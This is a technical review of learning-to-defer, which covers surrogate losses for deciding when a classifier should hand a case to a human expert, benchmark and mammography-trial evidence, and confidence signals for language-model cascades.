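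The other repair freezes the classifier and trains a new deferral score. Ideally, this score equals the classifier's error rate divided by the sum of that rate and the cost of deferring. In the running example, the classifier is wrong 30% of the time and the radiologist 10%. If a consultation costs 0.05, the cost of deferring is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 0.67. Because this is above one half, the system defers. On an artificial problem with linear models, this repair did better than the margin because a linear model couldn't estimate the category probabilities reliably.

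### A surrogate that doesn't penalise neglect

None of these changes gives realizable consistency. When the expert is right, the cross-entropy surrogate contains both −log s_y and −log s_d, and the two shares can't both be near 1. Training therefore keeps fitting the true diagnosis even on films the system will defer.

Mozannar and colleagues put both shares inside one logarithm:

L_RS = −2 · log(s_y + 1[m = y] · s_d)

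The difference shows up on a film that the radiologist reads correctly. In both rows below the system defers, so it makes no error:

| Share of true diagnosis | Share of deferral | Cross-entropy surrogate | Realizable surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.63 | 0.02 |

The cross-entropy surrogate heavily penalizes a classifier that cannot classify this film. The realizable surrogate depends only on the sum of the two shares, so the classifier need not be accurate on films that the radiologist reads well.

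To prove realizable consistency, suppose the class contains a perfect pair, and that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class, as it does for linear models and many neural networks. Multiplying the perfect pair's scores by ever larger numbers pushes the largest share on each film towards 1. That share always belongs to the true diagnosis or to a radiologist who is right, so L_RS approaches zero. L_RS is at least 0.81 whenever the system makes an error, so the error rate must approach zero as the average loss does. The same scaling sends the cross-entropy surrogate to infinity, because the true diagnosis's share approaches zero on every deferred film.

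The hardness result explains why the realizable surrogate is not convex. If minimising a convex surrogate always found the perfect pair of lines, it would be an efficient algorithm for finding them, and no such algorithm exists unless NP = RP.

Madras and colleagues' earlier loss, which treats the classifier and the human as a mixture of two experts, also has realizable consistency but is not Bayes-consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on CIFAR-10, the model never learned to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell to zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring never offered an advantage.

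Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether their own surrogate was Bayes-consistent, and left open whether any surrogate could have both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong settled both questions in their 2024 paper. They replace the logarithm with a general decreasing function Ψ and write the loss as

cost · Ψ(s_y) + (1 − cost) · Ψ(s_y + s_d)

where "cost" is the cost of deferring that film. If this cost is 1 for an expert's error and 0 otherwise, choosing Ψ(t) = −log t gives L_RS up to a constant factor. They prove that this loss is Bayes-consistent, with an H-consistency bound in which Γ(t) is √(2t). For other costs, such as a price per consultation, they prove all three guarantees only for Ψ(t) = 1 − t.

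If the running example has two diagnoses and the radiologist is equally accurate on both, minimising L_RS gives deferral a share of 0.75 and the likelier diagnosis 0.21, a much larger lead than 0.474 to 0.368. But the shares now depend on which diagnoses the expert gets wrong, so we can no longer infer the expert's accuracy from s_d alone.

For one expert and no consultation price, the guarantees are:

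| Training loss | Bayes-consistent | Error bound | Realizable-consistent | Convex in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate log-losses (comparison rule) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cross-entropy with an extra category | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-vs-all | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | No | No | Yes | No |
| Realizable surrogate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any loss with "Yes" in both of the last two columns would run into the hardness result.

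### Losses for a fixed classifier

A hospital that can't retrain its classifier needs a loss for the deferral rule alone. Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, designed a family of these in 2023. For one expert and no consultation price, the logarithmic version is

−1[h(x) = y] · log s_keep − 1[m = y] · log s_d

where h(x) is the fixed classifier's answer and the two shares add up to 1. If p is the classifier's chance of being right and q the expert's, the best shares are p/(p + q) and q/(p + q). With 0.7 and 0.9, these are 0.44 and 0.56, so the system defers. The difference between the shares is (p − q)/(p + q), the score that Soen and colleagues' density-ratio method approaches at low temperatures. It has the same weakness when deferrals are scarce, which is that it favours films on which both readers do badly.

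The H-consistency bound adds the errors of the two training stages. If the classifier's log-loss is within ε₁ of its minimum and the deferral loss is within ε₂ of its minimum, the system's excess error is at most √(2ε₁) + 2√(2ε₂). If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.0002, the bound is 0.06. This form of the bound assumes that the chosen models can reach the unrestricted minimum of each loss, so it doesn't cover the accuracy that staged training loses when the models have limited capacity.

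Mao and colleagues proved realizable consistency only when each deferral carries the same penalty, whatever the expert answers. We learn little about deferral from that result, because if the penalty is above zero, a system with zero loss never defers and its classifier must already be perfect. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the guarantee to penalties that depend on the expert's errors. If some rule in the class always picks a correct reader, minimizing their new losses finds such a rule. The proof covers a fixed classifier with one expert, and larger groups under further assumptions. Because the classifier is fixed, the new losses can't correct one that learned to read the wrong films.

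### Several experts

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that adding an extra category for each expert, such as each radiologist in a hospital, is a flawed way to handle multiple experts.

In the cross-entropy surrogate, the denominator grows from 1 + q to 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. If the hospital in the running example has four radiologists who always give the same answer, the denominator is 4.6. The most likely diagnosis gets a share of 0.152 and each radiologist gets 0.196. The decision doesn't change, but all the shares shrink. Films on which many experts are right also dominate training, though these tend to be the easy films, where the choice of reader matters least. If six experts out of eight are right, the loss contains seven terms instead of one, and Montreuil and colleagues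 show that its gradient grows accordingly.

One of several attempted repairs is a loss from Liu and colleagues (2026) that gives credit only to the correct expert with the highest score. This lowers the other correct experts' scores, so a specialist who is seldom needed may never be chosen. In an artificial test by Montreuil and colleagues, a model trained with this loss never chose the specialist on cases that the specialist and another expert both got right.

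In their 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues aim for realizable consistency with several experts, and find that the logarithm no longer works. When two experts are both right, their formula gives the true diagnosis's own term a weight of −1. With a logarithm, the loss then falls without limit as that diagnosis's share approaches zero, however many errors the system makes elsewhere. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the formula simplifies to

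1 − (total share of all the options that would be right)

The loss is 0.3 when the true diagnosis has a share of 0.3, a radiologist who is right has a share of 0.4, and a radiologist who is wrong has a share of 0.2. This surrogate loss has all three guarantees.

It can still be very hard to train. Montreuil and colleagues calculate that if the correct options have a total share S, the combined push towards them is S(1 − S). That is 0.25 when S is 0.5 but about 0.01 when S is 0.01, so the network learns very slowly when it is most wrong. In their CIFAR-10 test, the classifier trained with this loss was right on about 10% of images, no better than guessing among the ten categories. They gave every method the same training budget, so other settings might have helped. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong had tested the same Ψ with a single expert and found accuracy similar to that of the other surrogates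 on three datasets.

Montreuil and colleagues propose a "decoupled" loss instead. It adds ordinary log-loss for the diagnoses to the average log-loss on one yes-or-no question per expert, multiplied by a weight λ. The system then compares the highest diagnosis probability with the highest expert accuracy and picks the larger. This is the comparison rule with several experts. With one expert and λ = 1, the loss has the same formula as the hybrid that Narasimhan and colleagues used in 2022. For J experts, Montreuil and colleagues prove that

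excess system error ≤ max(2√2, √(2J/λ)) · √(excess surrogate loss)

If λ grows in proportion to the number of experts, J, the constant doesn't increase. For the cross-entropy surrogate, the constant is √(2(J + 1)), which rises from 2 with one expert to 5.7 with fifteen.

Under a decoupled loss, the experts' answers never directly affect the classifier's scores. Montreuil and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also keeps the classifier from giving up films that the expert reads well, so the loss can't be realizable-consistent. This matters little for a large network that can learn every kind of film, but a linear model may lose as much performance as it would under staged training.

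### Outside every guarantee

All these results assume the surrogate loss is at or near its minimum, and none of them shows how to minimize it. There may be no efficient way to minimize the realizable surrogate, although gradient descent reached zero training error in Mozannar and colleagues' tests on linear problems with a perfect pair. Even the convex surrogates are convex only in the scores, not in a deep network's weights, so training a deep network can stall with any of the surrogates.

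A hospital also can't check how close its system's surrogate loss is to the minimum, because the minimum depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. An H-consistency bound therefore can't be turned into an error rate for a particular system. The hospital can instead bound that error rate using held-out films.

Small samples add a further error. For problems with two categories, Mozannar and Sontag analyse an ideal procedure that minimises the actual number of system errors on the training films. Their bound on its error rate for new films includes terms for the complexity of both the classifier and the rule. One of the rule's terms depends on a sample half as large as the number of films the expert is expected to misread. With 1,000 readings and a 5% error rate, that is 25 films, so there is little evidence about when not to defer to a very accurate radiologist. On an artificial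 problem with 1,000 training cases, Mozannar and colleagues' exact search still had an error rate of 11.2% on new cases, against 7.5% for the best possible system.

The definitions also assume that the expert stays the same. Montreuil and colleagues leave the case of experts who change or become unavailable for later work. The surrogate with the most guarantees may be the most vulnerable to such a change, because it lets the classifier ignore the films that the original radiologist read well. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding ordinary log-loss on all films to keep the classifier accurate on those ones, but the combined loss is no longer realizable-consistent.

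## How do the simple rules perform in experiments?

In experiments, surrogates clearly outperform the simple rules when training data is scarce or the expert is an artificial specialist, but most of that lead disappears when the expert's answers come from real people. The guarantees describe what happens near a surrogate's minimum, so a hospital can learn only from experiments how large the gap is on a few thousand real cases.

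### Simulated experts on small photographs

Mozannar and Sontag compared their cross-entropy surrogate with the comparison rule on CIFAR-10, using ten simulated experts. Expert k always recognises the first k of the ten categories and guesses at random on the rest, so expert 5 is right on 55% of all images. The classifier, a 28-layer network, was right on 90.47% by itself. These are some of the system accuracies, in per cent:

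| Categories the expert knows | Comparison rule | Surrogate, α = 1 | Surrogate, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.47 | 90.41 | 90.92 |
| 3 | 90.71 | 91.47 | 91.94 |
| 5 | 92.52 | 93.40 | 93.66 |
| 7 | 95.50 | 96.49 | 97.11 |
| 9 | 98.05 | 97.70 | 99.00 |

The paper reports an average lead of 1.01 points for the surrogate, but that figure is for the version with α = 0.5, which is not Bayes-consistent. With α = 1, the setting the consistency proof covers, the lead averages about 0.45 points over the ten experts, and the comparison rule is slightly ahead for three of them.

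Setting α to 0.5 halves the reward for naming the right category on images that the expert also gets right, which makes the system defer more readily. Let p be the probability of the most likely category and q the expert's chance of being right. If the expert's errors don't depend on the category, the system defers when q exceeds p(1 − q/2), rather than when q exceeds p. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, it defers because 0.6 is more than 0.56, even though the classifier is more likely to be right. The extra deferral does little harm on CIFAR-10, where the expert is either perfect or guessing, but it could do more with a radiologist who is moderately good at everything.

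Another baseline learned to recognise the expert's categories and deferred every image that seemed to belong to them. It scored 1.94 points below the surrogate on average, although it would be optimal if its recognition were perfect. The rule ignores the classifier's confidence, so when it misidentifies an image's category, it may send an easy image to an expert who can only guess.

On CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the categories it knew. The consistent version of the surrogate scored an average of 1.60 points higher than the comparison rule when the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories. Outside that range, the two were about equal.

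### Why the gap grows with little data

Mozannar and Sontag also varied the number of training images, using expert 5 and α = 1. With 2,000 images, the surrogate reached 70.12% and the comparison rule 62.33%. Their explanation is that the comparison rule has to train two networks and the surrogate only one. The figures for the images each system kept add some detail:

| Training images | Comparison rule: coverage | Comparison rule: accuracy on kept images | Surrogate: coverage | Surrogate: accuracy on kept images |
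|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.3% | 50.3% | 25.7% | 62.8% |
| 2,000 | 72.9% | 59.0% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| 10,000 | 65.9% | 78.7% | 46.5% | 82.1% |
| 50,000 | 72.1% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 95.4% |

With 2,000 images, the comparison rule deferred 27% of the test images and the surrogate deferred 64%. The system accuracies imply that the expert was right on about 71% of the images the comparison rule deferred and 69% of those the surrogate deferred. The surrogate therefore used the expert more than twice as often with almost no loss in the expert's accuracy, while the comparison rule left most images to a classifier that got two in five of them wrong.

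The comparison rule's coverage hardly changed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 images, although its classifier became much more accurate. With calibrated scores, the rule should have deferred more when its classifier was worse. Overconfidence would explain why it didn't, since the networks were trained until they fit the training images perfectly. Mozannar and Sontag applied temperature scaling in their chest X-ray test but don't mention doing so for CIFAR-10. Some of the 7.8-point gap may therefore come from poor calibration, which a hospital could correct using held-out X-rays.

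### Human labels and simulated radiologists

CIFAR-10H adds about fifty people's answers to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag drew one answer per image as the expert's answer, which was correct 95.22% of the time on average. They trained on half of these images plus the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which have no human answers, and tested on the other half.

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept images | Human on deferred images |
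|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, missing human answers filled in | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.20% | 93.18% |
| Surrogate, fine-tuned on the human answers | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.77% |
| Comparison rule | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 90.94% |

The comparison rule did no better than the human alone. The surrogate was 1.2 points more accurate than the comparison rule, but it required 28 more consultations per 100 images. If each consultation counts as more than about 0.043 of an error, the comparison rule has the lower system loss at these settings, though a hospital that knew this weight would adjust both methods to it.

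The two methods were almost equally accurate on the hate-speech tweets, where the comparison rule had widened the gap in false positives. The surrogate was more accurate by 0.14 and 0.49 points with two of the simulated experts and less accurate by 0.18 points with the third.

In the chest X-ray test, the surrogate did best, the comparison rule came second and the threshold rule third, as the theory predicts. This order held for all five conditions and at every level of coverage. The simulated radiologist was right on every film with a support device and on 70% of the others. The measure was AUC, here the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a healthy one. The surrogate's best AUC exceeded the comparison rule's by 0.016 to 0.043, depending on the condition. When the radiologist was right on 70% of both kinds of film, the two simple rules tied, as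 they should when the expert is equally good on every case.

The threshold rule also never deferred any of these films that the classifier called "healthy". Most patients don't have the condition, so the classifier was very confident in those answers, and the expert never saw the films where the classifier had missed an illness.

### The 2023 benchmark

Mozannar and colleagues later ran seven methods on a much wider range of tasks. They trained every method with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and repeated each run on five random splits, with 70% of the cases for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They tuned the weight α in both the cross-entropy and the realizable surrogate. The version of the realizable surrogate they tested includes some ordinary log-loss, so it is not realizable-consistent. For the threshold rule, they chose the cutoff that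 maximized system accuracy on the validation cases, which was the rule's only use of the expert's answers.

Nine of the tasks in their main table have human answers. COMPASS concerns predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. ImageNet-16H contains photographs from 16 categories at four levels of added noise, and the two X-ray tasks are to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and cloudy areas in the lung (airspace opacity). The accuracies of the two simple rules and the three main surrogates, in per cent, were:

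| Task | Cases | Threshold rule | Comparison rule | Cross-entropy | One-vs-all | Realizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect pair exists | Any number | 88.2 | 91.8 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 97.9 |
| Synthetic, no perfect pair | Any number | 79.7 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert 5 | 60,000 | 74.7 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| COMPASS | 1,000 | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
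| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | 25,000 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 1,200 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 1,200 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 1,200 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 1,200 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
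| Pneumothorax | 4,000 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Airspace opacity | 4,000 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.3 |

The simple rules score 4 to 17 points below the realizable surrogate on the first three tasks, where the expert is artificial. The older mixture-of-experts loss, which is also realizable-consistent, scores highest on the first task, at 99.2%. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that all earlier methods failed on such data.

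On the nine tasks with human answers, the threshold rule has the top score on four, the realizable surrogate on three and the one-vs-all loss on one. On the remaining task, pneumothorax, four methods tie for the top score, including the comparison rule. The average scores are 86.6% for the threshold rule, 86.5% for the realizable surrogate, 86.2% for the comparison rule, 86.1% for the one-vs-all loss and 85.4% for the cross-entropy surrogate.

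Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison rule first, saying that it often performs well and outperforms the threshold rule. In their table, it outperforms the threshold rule in only five of the twelve rows, and in three of the nine with human answers. The advice may still be good for a hospital that expects its radiologists to be much better on some films than on others, but this benchmark is weak evidence for it.

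The researchers also tested two other lung conditions that the table leaves out. No method produced a team more accurate than the human alone on either condition.

### How much of the table is noise?

The table has no error bars, and many of its gaps are so small that they could be chance. Each test set has 240 photographs, a fifth of the 1,200. At an accuracy of 87%, the standard error on one test set is about 2.2 points, and averaging five splits reduces it to 1 point at best. At noise level 95, the threshold rule leads the comparison rule by 0.7 points, or fewer than two photographs per split. On COMPASS, the best and worst of the seven methods differ by only 2 points, or four defendants out of 200.

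These standard errors overstate the uncertainty somewhat, because all the methods are tested on the same cases and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Some gaps are also harder to attribute to chance, such as the threshold rule's 4.9-point lead over the cross-entropy surrogate at the highest noise level, which is about 12 photographs per split. But three of the threshold rule's four top scores come from a single collection of photographs, so the four are not independent.

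The table shows that any advantage the surrogates have over thresholding on human data is usually too small for tests of this size to detect. It doesn't establish that thresholding is better than the alternatives.

One reason may be the small amount of human data. For ImageNet-16H, the comparison rule uses about 840 human answers to learn which photographs people will misjudge, while the threshold rule only has to fit one number. Another possibility is that people's accuracy varied little between images, or varied in ways the model couldn't predict. The comparison rule's second model would then have little useful to learn and would mostly add error.

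Two of the datasets, the tweets and the X-rays, may also overstate the human expert's accuracy. The benchmark treats the consensus of several annotators as the truth and uses one of those annotators, picked at random, as the expert. The expert is then more likely to match the truth because their own answer helped form the consensus.

### Why the two CIFAR-10 tests disagree

With expert 5, the comparison rule was right on 92.5% of the images in the 2020 study and 62.1% in the 2023 study. The later study used a simple three-layer network instead of a 28-layer one, which lowered every method's score. But the comparison rule's score fell by about 30 points, while the cross-entropy surrogate's fell by about 15.

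Staged training can't be the main cause here, although it too should do the most harm when the network is simple. The threshold rule in the same test used a classifier trained in the same way, and it scored 74.7%. The comparison rule scored 12.6 points lower, even though the threshold rule ignores which images the expert knows, so the problem must be in the second network or in the comparison between the two networks' scores.

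Its 62.1% is not far above the 55% that the expert achieves alone, which suggests that it sent many images to an expert who was guessing. This would happen if the second network overestimated the expert, or if the classifier's scores were too low by comparison. We can't tell which happened from the published accuracies. The system trained with the mixture-of-experts loss scored exactly 55.0%, the accuracy it would have if it deferred every image. In the 2020 study, systems trained with the same loss mostly learned never to defer.

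The order of the methods on CIFAR-10H also changed. In 2020 the surrogate led the comparison rule by 1.2 points, but in 2023 the comparison rule led the cross-entropy surrogate by 0.8. The later study started from a pretrained network and had 7,000 training images with human answers, compared with 5,000 in the earlier one. When two methods swap places between studies of the same images, a hospital should trust a test on its own films more than either result.

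### Two tests from 2026

More recent experiments have mostly used other models as experts. Soen and colleagues, who found that a confidence threshold failed badly with a specialist in skin lesions, also tested the two-stage surrogate that Mao and colleagues designed for a fixed classifier. It failed just as badly on the skin lesions. On bowel tissue, it did well when deferring less than about 30% of the images but fell far behind the density-ratio method at higher rates. The strongest older methods were those that estimate the expert's advantage or confidence, which are closely related to the comparison rule. On clean data, the choice of method again made little difference.

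Montreuil and colleagues tested deferral to five experts, all pretrained models, on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. Choosing the best available model for each case would have been 9.8 points more accurate than always using the best single model. Their decoupled loss, which leads to a comparison rule with several experts, produced a classifier with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. Every surrogate that adds a category for each expert made the classifier worse than the one trained alone, and training with one of them led to every case being deferred.

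The system trained with the decoupled loss was only 93.4% accurate, which is lower than its own classifier's accuracy. If both figures cover all the test cases, deferring made the system less accurate, and it achieved none of the gain possible with perfect choices. The result supports using the decoupled loss to train a classifier more than using it to choose an expert.

These two studies support the earlier benchmark's finding that a simple threshold is hard to beat on ordinary data but fails when the expert is a specialist. They also correct the earlier picture by showing that a surrogate loss with a consistency proof can fail with a specialist too.

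### A risk score in breast screening

All these experiments use recorded or simulated answers. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in Sweden, tested a related rule in live medical practice. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either screening with AI or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

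In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This is closer to Raghu and colleagues' allocation of effort than to ordinary deferral, because a human read every mammogram.

The rule nevertheless works much like a confidence threshold. The program gave 3,800 examinations the highest score, 10, while radiologists found only 338 cancers in the whole AI group. Even if all 338 had been among those examinations, more than nine in ten of the women with that score would have had no detected cancer. "No cancer" is therefore usually the right answer even at the highest score, and confidence in that answer falls as the risk score rises.

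The manufacturer had calibrated the program to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of the women received a 10. The fixed cutoff therefore led to fewer double readings than the calibration implied, because its effect depends on the level of the scores as well as their order.

Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and made 44.2% fewer readings. False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers each group missed, measured as interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

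The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but we can't conclude from it that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

This is strong evidence for the whole procedure because biopsies and a cancer registry, not the radiologists' own readings, established who had cancer. The same sixteen radiologists also read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which one.

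The trial is much weaker evidence for the cutoff, because the AI did more than choose the number of readers. Radiologists could see the risk scores, and for scores of 8 and above the program marked suspicious areas, which they viewed after their own first reading. They were also told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Removing a second reader is unlikely to uncover more cancers, so the 76 additional cancers in the AI group were probably found because of this help, not the triage.

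To judge the cutoff itself, researchers would have to compare one reader with two on mammograms with the same score. The control group had two readers, but the program never scored its mammograms. A trial of the rule alone would give every radiologist the same AI support and vary only which women get a second reader, for example by selecting them by risk score in one group and selecting the same number at random in the other.

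The radiologists may also have changed during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the interim results, which covered the first 80,033 women, the AI group's detection rate was 1.2 times the control group's. By the end of the trial, the ratio was 1.29. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have grown used to reading with AI. If so, a deferral rule fitted to their early readings would have become out of date before the trial ended.

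### Designs that can compare rules

A paired study, in which the model and the radiologists each read every case, can reveal more about the rule. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An AI score above a preset cutoff sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the readings were independent, the researchers could count what different combinations of readers would have found.

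*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04). The review also pools the detection rates from ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study, but advises against using the pooled result because the three studies addressed different questions.

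CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues presented in 2023, uses this kind of data to learn a deferral rule. It combines a diagnostic model's scores with clinicians' performance to decide when the clinician should take over. Such a rule can be more flexible than a single cutoff. Among the clear, subtle and blurred films, it could learn to defer only the subtle ones, whose scores lie in the middle. But if the score is its only input, it can't separate films with the same score.

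With both readings for every case, researchers can test any number of rules, including a plain threshold, on the same patients and attribute the differences to the rules. But they can't observe how clinicians would read cases if a rule were in use. A radiologist who knows that the model has deferred a film may examine it more closely, or may expect to find disease. In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk scores partly so that they would be more alert with high-risk women and raise fewer false alarms with low-risk ones.

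## Do confidence thresholds work between language models?

In a language-model cascade, a small model answers each question first, and if its confidence is below a threshold, a larger, more expensive model answers instead. In tests, this usually works better than deferring the same number of questions at random, and it often beats any single model that costs as much on average. But low confidence mostly indicates that a question is hard, and the larger model gets some hard questions wrong too.

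### Measuring confidence in a text

A classifier's confidence is a single number, but a language model gives a probability to each token it writes, so a 30-token answer comes with 30 probabilities. Multiplying them, or equivalently adding their logarithms, gives the probability of the whole answer, which is the closest match to a classifier's confidence.

This score penalises long answers, as Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, showed. Every extra token has a probability below 1, so it lowers the product. Here are three ways to combine the probabilities of three invented answers:

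| Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens at 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 tokens at 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 29 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The product makes the second answer look less certain than the first, although the model was surer of every token in the second. The geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms, removes the penalty for length. But it ranks the third answer above the first, even though the third contains a doubtful token that may be the name or date the question asked for. The minimum catches that token because it scores each answer by its least probable token.

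Gupta and colleagues tested these scores on 17 datasets, with a small FLAN-T5 model deferring to a larger one. On TriviaQA, the area under the deferral curve was 13% lower with the summed logarithms than with random deferral, and 4% higher with the average. On Swahili questions, the sum was 10% above random and the average 5% below. Long outputs were sometimes a useful warning, because the small model's longest translations tended to be repetitive. No fixed way of combining the probabilities worked best on every dataset.

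Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as the same answer. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of samples puts the score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.35 if seven of ten samples give one answer, two give another, and one gives a third.

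Grouping sampled answers by meaning is error-prone. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that when several samples correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details, the entropy rose almost to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting the short answer before grouping. Sampling also can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero.

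The last option is to ask the model how sure it is. It can state a probability in words or judge whether its own answer is true, in which case the score is the probability it gives to "true". According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) compared eight confidence measures and found that token probabilities and small trained classifiers did better than confidence stated in words. The small models matched the larger ones on the 20% of questions where the small models were most confident.

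### Confidence as a switch for reasoning

The expert can also be the same model reasoning step by step. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly, then reason only if their confidence was low. They used seven datasets and chose each cutoff on a tenth of the questions, aiming to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy the models reached when they always reasoned.

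| Model | Accuracy, always direct | Accuracy, always reasoning | Signal that saved most reasoning | Questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 79.9% | Gap between the top two token probabilities | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | Probability of "true" | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | Probability of "true" | 91% |

No signal worked well for all three models. The probability of "true" was the best signal for Qwen3-32B but often did worse than random choice for GPT-OSS-20B. Confidence stated in words saved almost nothing, since the models still had to reason on about 99% or more of the questions.

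The problem was the confidence signal rather than the expert. If GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned exactly when its direct answer was wrong, it would have reasoned on 46% of questions and reached 85.0% accuracy. That is 5.1 points higher than when it always reasoned, so reasoning turned a correct direct answer into a wrong one on only about one question in twenty. On half of all questions, Qwen3-8B reasoned even though its direct answer was already right.

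### Does the score only detect hard questions?

Pishehvar and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on artificial arithmetic problems, using ten samples per question. In two runs, it identified the small model's errors with an AUC of 0.83 and 0.87. They then tried multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, a score that a program can compute from the question without running any model. This simple rule did about as well, with an AUC of 0.84 and 0.83.

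The same control gave a different result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. A Gemma-3 model with 1 billion parameters answered 250 problems ten times each, and one with 12 billion served as the expert. Here the researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the official solution. A working system would not have that solution, so this control had an unfair advantage. The AUCs were:

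| What the score should predict | Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model is wrong | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Only the large model is right | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| The large model is wrong | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Semantic entropy was much better than difficulty at finding the small model's errors, and a second sample of 150 problems confirmed this. But semantic entropy predicted the large model's errors no better than difficulty did.

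Difficulty does badly in the second row partly because deferral helps most on problems of medium difficulty. Both models solve the easiest problems and fail the hardest. The researchers therefore added a second control that scores each problem by how often deferral helped on others of similar difficulty. They recommend comparing any signal with the better of the two controls. Semantic entropy beat both controls on GSM8K.

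Using semantic entropy to choose which 56% of the problems to defer gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random deferral and 48.4% for the large model alone. The small model's answer was the most common of ten it generated for each problem, which helped it compete with a large model that answered only once. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions and lowered these accuracies.

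Results on one dataset don't reliably predict results on another. Token probabilities predicted the small model's errors with an AUC of 0.65 on GSM8K, but only 0.43 on the arithmetic, which is worse than guessing. Repeating a run on the same questions changed the AUC of semantic entropy by up to about 0.04 for the small model's errors and up to about 0.05 for the cases where only the large model is right, so smaller differences between signals mean little.

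### The price of repeated samples

Sampling can cost more than the cascade saves. Suppose one answer from the small model costs 1 unit and one from the large model costs γ. A cascade that takes k samples and defers a share r of questions costs k + rγ per question, while always using the large model costs γ. The cascade is cheaper only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

A cascade that draws ten samples from the small model and defers 56% of questions saves money only if a call to the large model costs at least 23 times as much as one small-model sample. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated from the models' sizes that the ratio was 12. If one small-model sample costs 1 unit, their cascade cost about 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for sending every question straight to the large model.

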